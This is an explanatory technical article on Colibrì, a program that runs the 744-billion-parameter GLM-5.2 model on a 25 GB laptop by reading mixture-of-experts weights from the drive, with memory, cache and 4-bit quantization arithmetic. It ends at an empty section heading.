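# Colibrì: running a 1.5-terabyte AI model on a computer with 25 GB of memory

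## What was shown in July 2026, and the background needed to follow it

Colibrì, Italian for hummingbird, is a free program that runs very large AI language models on ordinary computers. Models of this size usually run on servers because they need several hundred gigabytes of fast memory. Colibrì keeps a small part of the model in the computer's memory and reads the rest from the solid-state drive in pieces while the model writes its answer. The Italian engineer Vincenzo released the program in July 2026 and showed it running GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, on a laptop with about 25 GB of memory, without using a graphics card. The laptop took ten to twenty seconds to produce each word or word fragment.

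### The release and its reception

Vincenzo publishes code on GitHub as JustVugg and posts on the programmers' forum Hacker News as vforno. The other projects on his GitHub profile range from network-monitoring tools to a small language model he wrote from scratch.

vforno announced Colibrì on Hacker News around 9 July. In *Show HN*, he wrote that he had tried GLM-5.2, found it comparable to Claude and GPT, and wondered whether it would even start on a machine like his without running out of memory. AI coding agents helped him find out. He wrote, "I just wanted it to work at all costs, even slowly." He reported a speed of about 0.1 tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes as one unit.

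The machine was a 12-core Windows laptop running Colibrì under WSL2, a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine. The model was stored on a virtual drive, a very large file that Linux treats as a disk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, a press report of 11 July, that drive read at 1 GB per second. This is slow for a modern drive. The Sleeping Robots blog post *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* gives 2.9 to 3.0 GB per second for a fairly ordinary drive, measured with Colibrì's own test tool.

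The announcement gives two figures for the laptop's memory, 32 GB near the beginning and 25 GB near the end, and vforno mentions 32 again in the discussion underneath. Both may be right. WSL2 gives Linux only a share of the machine's memory, so a program running there could well have access to only 25 GB of the laptop's 32, though that is a guess. JustVugg used the smaller figure in the one-line description of *JustVugg/colibri*, and it also appears in the headlines.

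The announcement had 313 points on Hacker News after sixteen hours and eventually reached 937. GitHub users star projects that interest them, and SourcePulse's *colibri by JustVugg* listed 2,386 stars when the project was about a week old. The Italian company noze counted roughly 11,500 by mid-July, and the project had 25,700 by August. On 14 July, yuri packaged the program for the FreeBSD operating system (*misc/colibri*).

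The comments on Hacker News are better evidence about use than the project's stars, which mostly measure curiosity. Commenters were both admiring and sceptical. One had found models useful at 1 token per second when left to work on a task overnight, but thought 0.1 tokens per second was of very little use. Another pointed out that hosted services offered GLM-5.2 free and far faster, and someone replied that people who run models at home also care about privacy. Tom's Hardware called the speed unusable for conversation, which it said takes 20 to 30 tokens per second.

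The arithmetic supports the sceptics. An answer of 300 tokens, a little over 200 words, takes 50 minutes at 0.1 tokens per second and 100 minutes at 0.05. GLM-5.2 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, unless the user turns that off. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) quotes a count of 43,000 tokens per task in the main set of tests run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At Colibrì's initial speed, one such task would take the laptop five to ten days.

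### What "1.5 TB" and "25 GB" mean

A parameter, or weight, is one of the numbers that a model learns in training and then uses to process any text. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion of them. In the most precise version that its maker publishes, each takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so together they take up 1,488 GB, which headlines round to 1.5 TB.

Colibrì runs a smaller copy of the model instead of that file. Its converter starts from a 756 GB 8-bit version, which the maker also publishes, and stores each weight in 4 bits (half a byte), reducing the total to about 370 GB. This technique, called quantization, loses some precision, so the laptop ran a coarser copy of GLM-5.2, though one with all its parameters. In July, jlnsrk put a converted copy online (*GLM-5.2*) so that other people could skip the larger download and a day of converting.

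Of those 370 GB, about 10 GB stays in memory the whole time. The other 360 GB stays on the drive, and generating each new token requires about 11 GB of it.

| Size | What it is |
|---|---|
| 1.5 TB | GLM-5.2 at 16 bits per weight |
| 756 GB | GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per weight, the converter's starting point |
| about 370 GB | the 4-bit file that Colibrì ran in July 2026 |
| 25 GB (or 32 GB) | all the memory of the developer's laptop |
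| about 11 GB | the weights on the drive that one token needs |
| 9.9 GB | the weights that stay in memory |

The 25 GB figure is the memory of one particular laptop. That memory had to hold the 9.9 GB, the operating system, the model's working data and as many recently used pieces as still fitted. The current documentation for JustVugg's *colibri* lists 16 GB as the minimum to start GLM-5.2 and 24 GB to run it at the measured speeds.

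At 1.5 terabytes, the original model is sixty times the size of the computer's 25 GB of memory. Quantization, which many other programs also use, shrinks the model by a factor of four. The quantized model is still about fifteen times the size of the memory, so Colibrì reads from the drive what doesn't fit.

### GLM-5.2

The model comes from Z.ai, a Beijing company. Z.ai grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). It released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later, so anyone could download and run the model. At the time, Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models. The model accepts and produces only text, and can take in up to a million tokens at once.

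The weights carry the permissive MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, alter and redistribute them, including commercially. This matters for Colibrì because a converted copy, such as jlnsrk's, is a redistributed, altered version of the weights. Colibrì's own code is under a different permissive licence, Apache 2.0.

Sources disagree slightly about the model's size. Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, and *GLM 5.2*, a report in the French trade publication LeMagIT, both list 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active for any one token. Willison gives 753 billion parameters and a size of 1.51 TB. The smaller count probably leaves out the MTP head, an extra layer that Z.ai ships with the model and that guesses several tokens ahead to save time. The experts in that layer (explained below) hold between 9 and 10 billion parameters, almost exactly the difference between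 the two counts.

Z.ai has since released a successor, GLM-5.3. The download page for the Colibrì version, *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)*, quotes Z.ai as saying that the base model is unchanged and all the gains come from later training. The two models' files are so similar that Colibrì for a time displayed the name GLM-5.2 at startup when running GLM-5.3.

### Tokens, layers and experts

A language model produces text one token at a time. The tokens so far pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by that layer's weights and passes the result to the next layer. The final output is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and sends it through the whole stack to get the next token. A 300-token answer takes about 300 passes, which have to run one after another.

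A conventional, "dense" model uses every weight in every pass. GLM-5.2 is instead a mixture of experts. In 75 of its layers, most of the weights are divided into 256 blocks called routed experts. Each of these layers has its own experts and its own router, a small network that scores the experts for the current token. The layer runs the token through the eight experts with the best scores, combines their results, and skips the other 248.

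Some weights serve every token regardless: the attention, which relates a token to the text before it, an expert in each layer that all tokens share, and the embeddings, which translate between tokens and numbers. Together these come to about 17 billion weights. One routed expert has about 38 million and takes up 19 MB at 4 bits. The figures for a single token follow from this:

- 75 layers × 8 experts = 600 routed experts
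- 600 × 38 million ≈ 23 billion weights, and with the 17 billion that every token uses, about 40 billion
- 600 × 19 MB ≈ 11.4 GB to fetch

Forty billion parameters are 5.4 per cent of the model. The remaining 95 per cent can stay where they are stored while the model processes the current token, but they must be available because the next token may need any of them.

The word "expert" is misleading, because an expert is a block of weights inside one layer and cannot read a question or write a reply. No one assigned it a subject. Any division of labour among the experts came out of training, and a question about medicine is not handed to one medical expert for the whole answer. Tom's Hardware wrongly describes experts as sub-models that answer different topics, and estimates that a query might involve tens of them, perhaps more than a hundred, when the first token alone involves 600.

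Some experts are still chosen more often than others, and which ones depends partly on the kind of text. Colibrì therefore keeps in memory the experts that a user's own conversations have needed most. But the selection changes with every token, in every layer. If the popular picture were accurate, the program could load a few specialists when a question arrived and not read from the drive again until the next question.

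### Why the speed of memory sets the speed of the text

The processor has to fetch each weight before computing with it, and when producing one token it uses that weight for only one multiplication and addition. The fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. JustVugg, in *colibri v1.7.0*, reports a peak of 253 billion multiply-and-add steps per second for one of the program's processor routines. At that rate, the 40 billion steps needed for one token would take about a sixth of a second. The routine reaches its peak only when it handles several tokens together, so a single token would be slower, but even at a tenth of that rate the arithmetic would take less than two seconds. Reading 11.4 GB from a drive that delivers 1 GB per second takes more than eleven seconds.

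A computer has up to three places to keep weights, and the faster ones are smaller. Graphics memory, which is on the graphics card, is the fastest and usually holds 8 to 32 GB on a consumer card. The table below uses a speed of 1.8 TB per second for it, a figure for Nvidia's RTX 5090 that a reader posted under the first Tom's Hardware report. RAM, the computer's main memory, is slower and larger. Two ordinary modules of the current type, DDR5, together deliver a little under 100 GB per second. Tom's Hardware's *Stripped-down Windows 11 for AI developers demands 64GB RAM* cites Microsoft's figure of 250 GB per second or more for a new class of PCs aimed at AI developers. The solid-state drive can hold almost any model but is at least thirty times slower than RAM.

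| Where the weights are | Usual capacity | Reading speed | Time to read 11.4 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics memory (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 0.006 s |
| RAM, PC for AI developers | 64 to 128 GB | 250 GB/s | 0.05 s |
| RAM, ordinary PC | 16 to 64 GB | just under 100 GB/s | 0.12 s |
| Solid-state drive (PCIe 4.0) | 1 to 4 TB | 3 GB/s | 4 s |
| Vincenzo's virtual drive | one file on the laptop's drive | 1 GB/s | 11 s |

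Dividing the bytes a token needs by the read speed of the memory or disk that holds them gives a fair first estimate of the time per token on any machine. The setup program that now comes with Colibrì makes its predictions in much the same way. For the July laptop, reading 11.4 GB per token at 1 GB per second gives about 0.09 tokens per second, within the reported range of 0.05 to 0.1. The first figures came from the developer, and their agreement with what the hardware allows makes them somewhat more credible.

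The table also shows why people normally insist on fitting a model into fast memory. GLM-5.2 at 4 bits needs more than ten times the memory of the largest card listed, and about three times that of the developers' PC, which has 128 GB of RAM and costs about $4,000. One solution is to join several machines. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*, describes four of the company's small AI computers, linked by a fast network switch, that together hold a 4-bit GLM-5.2. They generate 20 to 22 tokens per second, at least two hundred times faster than the July laptop. Even with four machines, the owner removed 15 per cent of the routed experts to make room.

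If GLM-5.2 were a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the laptop would have to read nearly the whole 370 GB from the drive each time, taking about six minutes per token. Because GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts, it uses only some of its weights for each token, which reduces the time to eleven seconds. Vincenzo's program depends on this property, which Z.ai built in mainly to make a large model cheaper to run on servers.

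### From one C file to thirteen engines

The July program was a single file of about 1,300 lines written in C, plus a few small helper files. It ran one model and used only the processor. Vincenzo acknowledged having no better hardware to test on and asked readers to send in results from their own.

They sent code as well. By late July, JustVugg's *colibri v1.2.0* listed fixes for Nvidia and AMD graphics hardware and a web page that shows the experts at work. Version 1.7.0, around 20 August, included 71 sets of changes, many of them from outsiders. One contributor, kreuzzelg, supplied the engine (the project's term for the C program that runs one model family) for a sixth family, Qwen3.6 from the Chinese company Alibaba. The eighth family followed about eleven days later in *colibri v1.10.0*. In the notes to that release, JustVugg also acknowledged that an automatic check for memory errors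 had been testing an old copy of the program and passing it every time. Once the check was fixed, two real bugs came to light.

In late 2026 the project is at version 2.2.0, which has thirteen engines. Ten run language models, one draws pictures, and two run small models that choose among fixed answers and attach a probability to each. Graphics cards can now do part of the work, but no engine requires one. GLM-5.2 is still the reference model. A new 429 GB file replaced its first one because the model gives better answers with it.

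The setup program examines the computer and recommends the most capable model it expects to run smoothly, at 20 tokens per second or more. It halves the estimated speed of any model that has to read its experts from the drive. On most home computers this rule favours a smaller model that fits in memory, so a newcomer who accepts the recommendation may never see Colibrì read experts from the drive, the technique that made it known.

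The largest model on the current list is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56 TB download, so Colibrì now runs a file as large as the one in the July headlines. JustVugg reports a speed of about 9.4 seconds per token on a machine that reads experts at 6.3 GB per second.

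## Which parts of the model stay in memory and which stay on disk

Colibrì divides the weights of GLM-5.2 between memory and drive according to how likely they are to be needed. Keeping a gigabyte of always-used weights in memory avoids reading a gigabyte from the drive for every token, while keeping a gigabyte of experts there avoids a read only when the router picks one of them. This rule suits GLM-5.2 because its always-used weights are a small part of the model. Their size can be calculated from the dimensions that Z.ai publishes with the weights.

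### The size of one expert

Inside the model, a token travels from layer to layer as a list of 6,144 numbers. An expert consists of three matrices, or tables of weights. Two of them each turn the list into 2,048 numbers, the program merges the two results, and the third matrix turns the merged list back into 6,144. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives both dimensions in its overview of the model, and they fix the size of an expert:

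- 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 = 37,748,736 weights
- at half a byte each, 18.9 MB

The 600 experts used for one token therefore hold 22.6 billion weights and take up 11.3 GB, which the developer rounds to 11. This is the most data the computer has to read from the drive for each token, since it doesn't need to read experts that are already in memory.

The figure has grown a little since July. A 4-bit file contains scaling factors along with its weights, and the newer files contain more of them to preserve accuracy. The page for *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)* lists 21.2 MB per expert, or 12.7 GB per token, although colibrì's documentation still gives 11 GB.

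### The weights that every token uses

Multiplying out the remaining dimensions accounts for all 753.3 billion weights in Z.ai's file. The sizes below are for the first 4-bit version, though it stores the word tables in 8 bits and the routers in 32 bits.

| Part | Weights | Size | Where Colibrì keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts in 75 layers | 724.8 billion | 363 GB | drive |
| Routed experts in the MTP head | 9.7 billion | 5 GB | drive |
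| Attention in 78 layers | 12.9 billion | 6.4 GB | memory |
| Shared experts | 2.8 billion | 1.4 GB | memory |
| Three layers without experts | 0.7 billion | 0.3 GB | memory |
| Input and output word tables | 1.9 billion | 1.9 GB | memory |
| Routers | 0.1 billion | 0.5 GB | memory |
| Rest of the MTP head, sparse-attention weights | 0.5 billion | under 0.5 GB | memory, when in use |

Attention makes up most of the part of the model that stays in memory. The whole model has 743.4 billion weights without the MTP head, so the published figure of 744 billion excludes the head.

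The five main rows for parts that stay in memory add up to about 10.6 GB before rounding, while Colibrì reports 9.9 GB when it starts. The program probably counts a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, as a lot of software does, which would make the two figures agree.

The weight counts also differ slightly. vforno puts the resident part at about 17 billion weights, while the same five rows hold 18.4 billion. The difference is mostly the input table, which has a row of 6,144 numbers for each of the 154,880 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Each token uses only one row of that table, so the table can be left out of the count of active weights. The remaining 17.5 billion plus the 22.6 billion in the chosen experts make 40.1 billion, the "40 billion active" in Z.ai's description.

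The input table is also an exception to the rule about what belongs in memory. It takes up nearly a gigabyte, but each token needs only one row, about 6 KB. Reading that row from disk instead would take almost no time and free enough memory for about 50 experts.

The minimum memory a model needs depends more on the size of the part that stays in memory than on the model's total size. Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that Colibrì also runs, needs at least 120 GB as downloaded because its file stores the always-used weights in 16 bits. Once those weights are converted, 25 GB is enough. Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2 but needs only twice as much memory to start, 32 GB.

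The user anemll published a differently divided version of GLM-5.2 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, for another program that reads experts from the drive. Its always-used part takes up 15.5 GB, 1.5 times as much as Colibrì's, and its experts take up only 213 GB. At roughly 11 MB per expert, each token requires reading less than 7 GB from the drive. On a laptop with 25 GB of memory, the larger resident part would leave little room for anything else. anemll tested this version on a Mac with 128 GB.

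### How many experts there are

vforno announced 21,504 routed experts, which he described as 256 in each of 75 layers plus those in the MTP head. jlnsrk repeats the number. It can't be right. The 75 layers have 19,200 experts between them, so the MTP head would need another 2,304, nine times as many as any other layer.

The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.2-MTP-INT4*, a separate copy of the head, lists 256 experts. The hosting company FriendliAI lists 768 expert matrices for the head, three for each of the 256 experts. That brings the model's total to 19,456 experts, the number in the later user report by Sleeping Robots. The total number of weights also supports this figure, because 21,504 experts would hold 812 billion weights, more than Z.ai's entire file.

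The mistake doesn't affect speed, since a token uses 600 experts in either case, but it matters when checking the file size. At 18.9 MB each, 19,456 experts take up 368 GB, so the 370 GB usually quoted for the whole file is the size of the experts alone. The resident weights bring the total closer to 380 GB. Sleeping Robots downloaded a 384 GB copy that stores the MTP head in 8 bits instead of 4, which adds about 5 GB.

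### Fitting the program into 25 GB

Besides the resident weights, Colibrì needs working buffers for calculations in progress, a KV cache and an expert cache. The KV cache holds attention data for the text so far, and the expert cache holds experts that the program has already read and may need again. With the July version of the program and its file, the total was:

memory = 9.9 GB + buffers + 0.18 MB × tokens of text + 18.9 MB × cached experts

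A 25 GB machine might divide its memory as follows. The amounts for the operating system and the buffers are assumptions.

| Use | Memory |
|---|---|
| Operating system and other programs | 3.0 GB |
| Resident weights | 9.9 GB |
| Working buffers | 1.4 GB |
| KV cache for 4,096 tokens | 0.7 GB |
| Expert cache | 10.0 GB |

This is close to the most Colibrì would use. SourcePulse reports that the program limits its own memory use and peaks at around 20 GB during a chat, which would leave about 8 GB for experts.

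A 10 GB cache holds about 530 experts, or 2.7 per cent of the total. That is about seven for each of the 75 layers, but every token uses eight per layer, so the cache can't hold even the experts that the previous token used. If routers chose at random, fewer than three per cent of the experts they chose would be in the cache. Their choices are far from random, but a machine of this size still has to read most of each token's experts from the drive. The operating system helps a little by keeping copies of recently read data in free memory.

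The share of experts held in memory grows quickly as memory is added, because the resident part stays the same size. Sleeping Robots allowed Colibrì 100 GB on a 128 GB machine, and the program planned space for 56 experts in each of the 75 layers. Those 4,200 experts are 22 per cent of the experts in these layers and take up 79 GB. The resident weights bring the total to 89 GB. Measured use was between 86 and 89 GB, so the formula predicts memory use fairly well.

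### Why a dense model would gain nothing from a cache

A dense model of this size would have to read 370 GB for each token. Extra memory would hardly reduce that, because every token would use all the weights in the same order. Keeping a fixed 15 GB of the file in memory would save 15 GB of reading per token, or 4 per cent.

Colibrì's basic caching method, which discards whatever was used least recently, would save nothing. By the time the program returned to the first layer for the next token, the cache would have discarded that layer to make room for later ones. The same would happen at every later layer.

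Faster drives wouldn't help the dense model enough either. A commenter on vforno's announcement cited reviews of current consumer drives that read at 13 to 15 GB per second. At 14 GB per second, the dense model would still take about 27 seconds per token, while GLM-5.2 would spend 0.8 seconds per token on reading, even with an empty cache. Colibrì does run much smaller dense models. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B, for example, needs 20 GB of memory at 4 bits, which is enough to hold all its weights.

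### The memory that a conversation takes up

The KV cache is the only part of the memory budget that grows during use. When the model produces a token, each layer compares the current token with all the earlier ones. Each earlier token has a key, which is used to calculate its relevance, and a value, which contains the information the layer takes from it. Language-model programs store these keys and values in the cache so that they don't have to reprocess the entire text for each new token.

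GLM-5.2 makes this comparison 64 times in parallel in each layer, in units called heads. For each token, every head has a key of 256 numbers and a value of 256 numbers, so storing them all would take 64 × 512 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. The model instead reduces them to a summary of 512 numbers, from which the layer can compute the keys and values for all 64 heads. Another 64 numbers carry the token's position. Colibrì stores only these 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer than the full keys and values.

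The comparison is with the most wasteful alternative. Many models already save memory by having several heads share keys and values. Z.ai tested a version of that design that stores 2,048 numbers per token and layer, 3.6 times the 576 in the compressed form. According to the GLM-5 Team's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), compressed attention at first performed worse than the shared design, but a change to the training method closed the gap. Compressed attention also requires more arithmetic for each token the model generates.

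For Colibrì the saving is essential. The program originally stored each number in 32 bits, or 4 bytes, which gives:

- 576 numbers × 79 layers × 4 bytes = 182,016 bytes per token
- 182,016 bytes × 131,072 tokens = 23.9 GB

This matches the 23.9 GB that colibrì's documentation reports for GLM-5.3, which has the same dimensions. The figures match only if we count 79 layers, one more than the model's 78, so the engine apparently reserves space for the MTP head even though the GLM-5.3 file doesn't include one. Colibrì can now store the numbers in 16 bits, which halves the total to 11.9 GB.

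| Length of text | Uncompressed, 32-bit | Compressed, 32-bit | Compressed, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 42 GB | 0.7 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 43,000 tokens | 445 GB | 7.8 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 131,072 tokens | 1,357 GB | 23.9 GB | 11.9 GB |
| 1,048,576 tokens, the model's limit | 10,900 GB | 191 GB | 95 GB |

Because the KV cache is compressed, it takes space from the expert cache only gradually. In 32-bit form, every 104 tokens use as much memory as one expert. Without compression, about 1,000 tokens would fill 10 GB, making even a short conversation impossible on the laptop.

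The 43,000 tokens in the table are the average that Artificial Analysis counted for one of its test tasks. In the budget above, the expert cache and the KV cache share 10.7 GB. On the 25 GB machine, a conversation of 43,000 tokens would leave just under 3 GB for experts, or about two per layer, with a 32-bit KV cache, and nearly 7 GB with a 16-bit one. The KV cache alone would fill the 10.7 GB at about 59,000 tokens in 32-bit form or 118,000 in 16-bit form, so a text of 131,072 tokens doesn't fit in either. The laptop can run GLM-5.2, but with only a small part of the million-token context that Z.ai advertises.

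### Sparse attention

GLM-5.2 has a second way of handling long texts, called sparse attention. A small network, the indexer, scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that the indexer still has to compare each token with all the earlier ones, which adds noticeable computation in very long texts. GLM-5.2 reduces this computation by running the indexer in one layer out of four and reusing its selection in the next three.

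This reduces calculation, but it doesn't shrink the KV cache. The selection changes with each token, so the program must keep the data for all earlier tokens. *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026), published by the vLLM server project, describes moving the unselected data from graphics memory to main memory. Colibrì's laptop already has this data in main memory, and the only larger place left is the drive.

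In July, vforno said he would implement sparse attention if possible. The documentation for version 2.2.0 describes GLM-5.2's compressed attention and mentions sparse attention only for another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The GLM engine probably still compares each token with the whole text, but the documentation doesn't confirm this.

llama.cpp, another popular program for running models at home, started out the same way. It loaded the indexer's weights without using them, according to *model : glm-dsa load DSA indexer tensors as optional*, a note on a change to its code. The weights are too small for memory to be the obstacle. The page *GLM-5.2 — DSA indexer weights*, by the user philipjohnbasile, offers them as a separate download of about 227 MB for iliria, a program that also reads GLM-5.2's experts from the drive and switches to sparse attention once the text is long enough.

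Up to 2,048 tokens, full and sparse attention use the same data. At 131,072 tokens, full attention takes around 700 billion multiply-and-add steps for each new token, compared with 40 billion for all the active weights. Sparse attention would take about 11 billion, plus the indexer's work. Even at 253 billion steps per second, the peak rate JustVugg reported for one of the program's routines, full attention adds almost three seconds per token.

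The effect on the answers is less clear. Z.ai added sparse attention late in training and compared the result with a version that kept full attention. On four tests with texts of about 128,000 tokens, the sparse version scored higher on two, the same on one and three points lower on the fourth. Each version used the kind of attention it was trained with, so the tests don't measure how well GLM-5.2 works when a program runs it with full attention instead.

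## Four-bit weights and the quality of the answers

Colibrì reads about 11 GB from the drive for each token because it stores the experts in 4 bits per weight. At the original 16 bits, the same 600 experts would take up 45 GB, and the July laptop would have needed about 45 seconds per token. But rounding to 4 bits changes nearly every weight in the model, which can make the answers worse. How much worse depends on how the converter rounds. The project's first rounding method did enough damage that JustVugg now tells users to avoid the files it produced.

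### How a weight fits into four bits

A 4-bit number can have only 16 different values. To cover the range of a model's weights with so few, the converter stores a small whole number for each weight, plus a scale that a whole set of weights shares. The simplest method works like this:

- scale = largest weight in the set, ignoring its sign, ÷ 7
- stored number = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number
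- weight the program uses = stored number × scale

The stored numbers run from −7 to 7, which leaves one of the 16 four-bit values unused. Rounding can move a weight by up to half the scale. One unusually large weight raises the scale, which makes rounding coarser for every other weight in the set.

The first six weights in the table below initially form their own set. The largest is 0.070, so the scale is 0.01. Adding a seventh weight, 0.700, raises the scale to 0.1.

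| Original weight | Stored number, scale 0.01 | Weight used | Stored number, scale 0.1 | Weight used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 3 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.052 | −5 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.070 | 7 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.014 | −1 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.023 | 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.066 | −7 | −0.07 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.700 | – | – | 7 | 0.7 |

The six weights change by about 0.002 on average with the smaller scale and by 0.030, thirteen times as much, with the larger one. The larger scale turns three of them into zero and makes the other three the same size. The large weight keeps its exact value.

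In the July files, each set was a whole row of a weight matrix. jlnsrk's *GLM-5.2 — colibrì int4 container* describes the format as packed 4-bit numbers, rounded to the nearest value, with one 32-bit scale per row. "Container" is the project's word for a converted copy of a model. Rows in an expert are 6,144 or 2,048 weights long, so one outlier could spoil the precision of thousands of other weights.

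The newer files have one scale for every 64 weights, hence the "gs64" (group size 64) in their names. A row of 6,144 weights now has 96 scales. An outlier still does the same damage to the weights that share its scale, but there are only 63 of them.

The extra scales account for the extra size:

| | One scale per row | One scale per 64 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scales in one expert | 10,240 | 589,824 |
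| Space they take up | 0.04 MB | 2.4 MB |
| Bits per weight, scales included | 4.01 | 4.5 |
| Size of one expert | 18.9 MB | 21.2 MB |
| Whole model | 370 to 380 GB | 419 GB (GLM-5.3), 429 GB (GLM-5.2) |

The GLM-5.2 file is 10 GB larger than the GLM-5.3 one because it also contains the MTP head, stored in 8 bits. The larger experts require the computer to read an eighth more data for every token, which would add about 1.4 seconds per token on the July laptop. The project could have halved this extra reading by storing the scales in 16 bits, as many other formats do.

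### The answers that went in circles

A commenter under vforno's announcement, efficax, was one of the first people to try Colibrì on a bigger machine. It had a 32-core processor and 128 GB of memory, and produced 0.44 tokens per second. When efficax asked for the meaning of life, the answer started sensibly, with the idea that people give their own lives meaning. It then moved on to the number 42 from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, attributed a Churchill phrase to G. K. Chesterton, and began to repeat itself. By the end it was alternating between "The meaning of life is 42" and "The meaning of life is the meaning of life". At that speed, the answer must have taken most of an hour.

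Damaged weights can cause this kind of loop, but so can other things. efficax had used a speed setting, `--topp 0.7`, that makes the program skip experts with low scores, which also alters the answers. In reply, vforno asked whether efficax had the latest version and mentioned a change to the MTP head, which shouldn't matter here because the full model checks the head's guesses before accepting them. A program also keeps writing if it misses the marker that ends an answer. Version 1.2.0, released by late July, corrected the set of these markers for chat, according to JustVugg in *JustVugg/colibri v1.2.0*.

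That release pointed new users to the gs64 files. In colibrì's documentation, JustVugg now advises against the older per-row copies, saying they score about 9 points worse on quality and caused the looping answers in issue #455, a bug report on the project's GitHub. The answer from efficax shows the same symptom, and the date makes a per-row file very likely, but nothing connects it to that report.

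JustVugg reports the 9-point drop without naming the test, the number of questions or either file's score, which makes the figure hard to use. A fall from 90 to 81 per cent would nearly double the number of wrong answers, while a fall from 50 to 41 would raise it by less than a fifth. The drop also appears to be relative to the gs64 files. If so, it doesn't show how much those files lose against Z.ai's own version.

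Even so, 9 points is far more than other people have measured for 4-bit copies of GLM-5.2. If the figure is roughly right, the per-row scales are a more likely cause than the 4 bits. The old copies remained available, and Hugging Face counted 1,027 downloads of jlnsrk's in a single month. Sleeping Robots tested a 384 GB copy, whose size suggests that it also used per-row scales. Some early impressions of Colibrì's answers therefore come from files the project no longer recommends.

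### How other four-bit copies score

Several groups have made 4-bit copies of GLM-5.2 for servers and compared them with the 8-bit or 16-bit version. In the most thorough comparison, *GLM-5.2 — W4A16 (INT4) + BF16 MTP*, canada-quant ran both versions on the same machine with the same settings. In *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8* (2026), PhalaCloud mostly compared its copy with Z.ai's published scores. Two more copies, *GLM 5.2 W4A16* and *GLM 5.2 NVFP4*, also come with their own results.

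| Copy | Test | Questions | 4-bit | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| canada-quant | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 500 | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| canada-quant | MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 95.4% | 95.8% |
| PhalaCloud | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| *GLM 5.2 W4A16* | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 200 | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| *GLM 5.2 W4A16* | MMLU (general knowledge) | 200 | 86.5% | 80.0% |
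| *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* | HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* | GSM8K | 1,319 | 92.7% | 94.9% |

All four publishers conclude that the loss is small or too small to measure, but some of these tests were too imprecise to detect a small loss. On the 200 MMLU questions, the 4-bit copy beat the more precise version by 6.5 points. Rounding the weights is very unlikely to have improved the model, so the gain is presumably luck, and luck of that size could also hide a loss of several points. Similarly, PhalaCloud's copy scored 76.0 on a test of reasoning over long documents, above Z.ai's published 69.7.

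The 4-bit copy's least favourable result came on GSM8K, the largest sample in the table, where it got 96 of the 1,319 questions wrong and the original got 67 wrong. A gap this size would come up by chance only about one time in fifty, although one such gap is less surprising among five tests. The test conditions were also unusual for GLM-5.2. Both versions scored 69.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond in the same set of tests, more than 20 points below Z.ai's figure, so the model was probably allowed little reasoning before it answered.

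These copies also differ from Colibrì's in which parts they round to 4 bits, and that probably matters. canada-quant and PhalaCloud put only the routed experts in 4 bits. They kept attention, shared experts and the other always-used parts in 8 or 16 bits, and *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* also leaves attention in 16. Colibrì rounds attention to 4 bits too. The page for *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)* labels the always-used part "8-bit" but lists its size as 10.6 GB. Its 18.4 billion weights would take up more than 18 GB at 8 bits, so most of them must still be in 4. Every token passes through these weights, so errors in them affect everything the model writes. Storing just the attention weights in 8 bits would take about 6 GB more memory, which is a lot on a 25 GB laptop.

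*GLM 5.2 W4A16* may be the closest match, because the 388 GB file is too small to hold the always-used weights in 16 bits. It is also the least tested copy.

The rounding methods differ too. canada-quant used GPTQ, which runs sample text through the model and, as it rounds some weights, adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the errors. PhalaCloud used AWQ, which uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and rescales them so that rounding distorts them less. Colibrì's first files used neither method, and nothing in the description of the newer ones suggests a change.

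One advantage of plain rounding in a model with 19,456 experts is that it needs no sample text, so it treats rarely and commonly used experts alike. canada-quant found that when sample text reached only the experts the router selected, the rarely used ones got too little data, and the resulting model wrote coherent-looking text but had lost much of its ability. Sending the sample text through every expert fixed the problem.

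### Four days of coding at Umans

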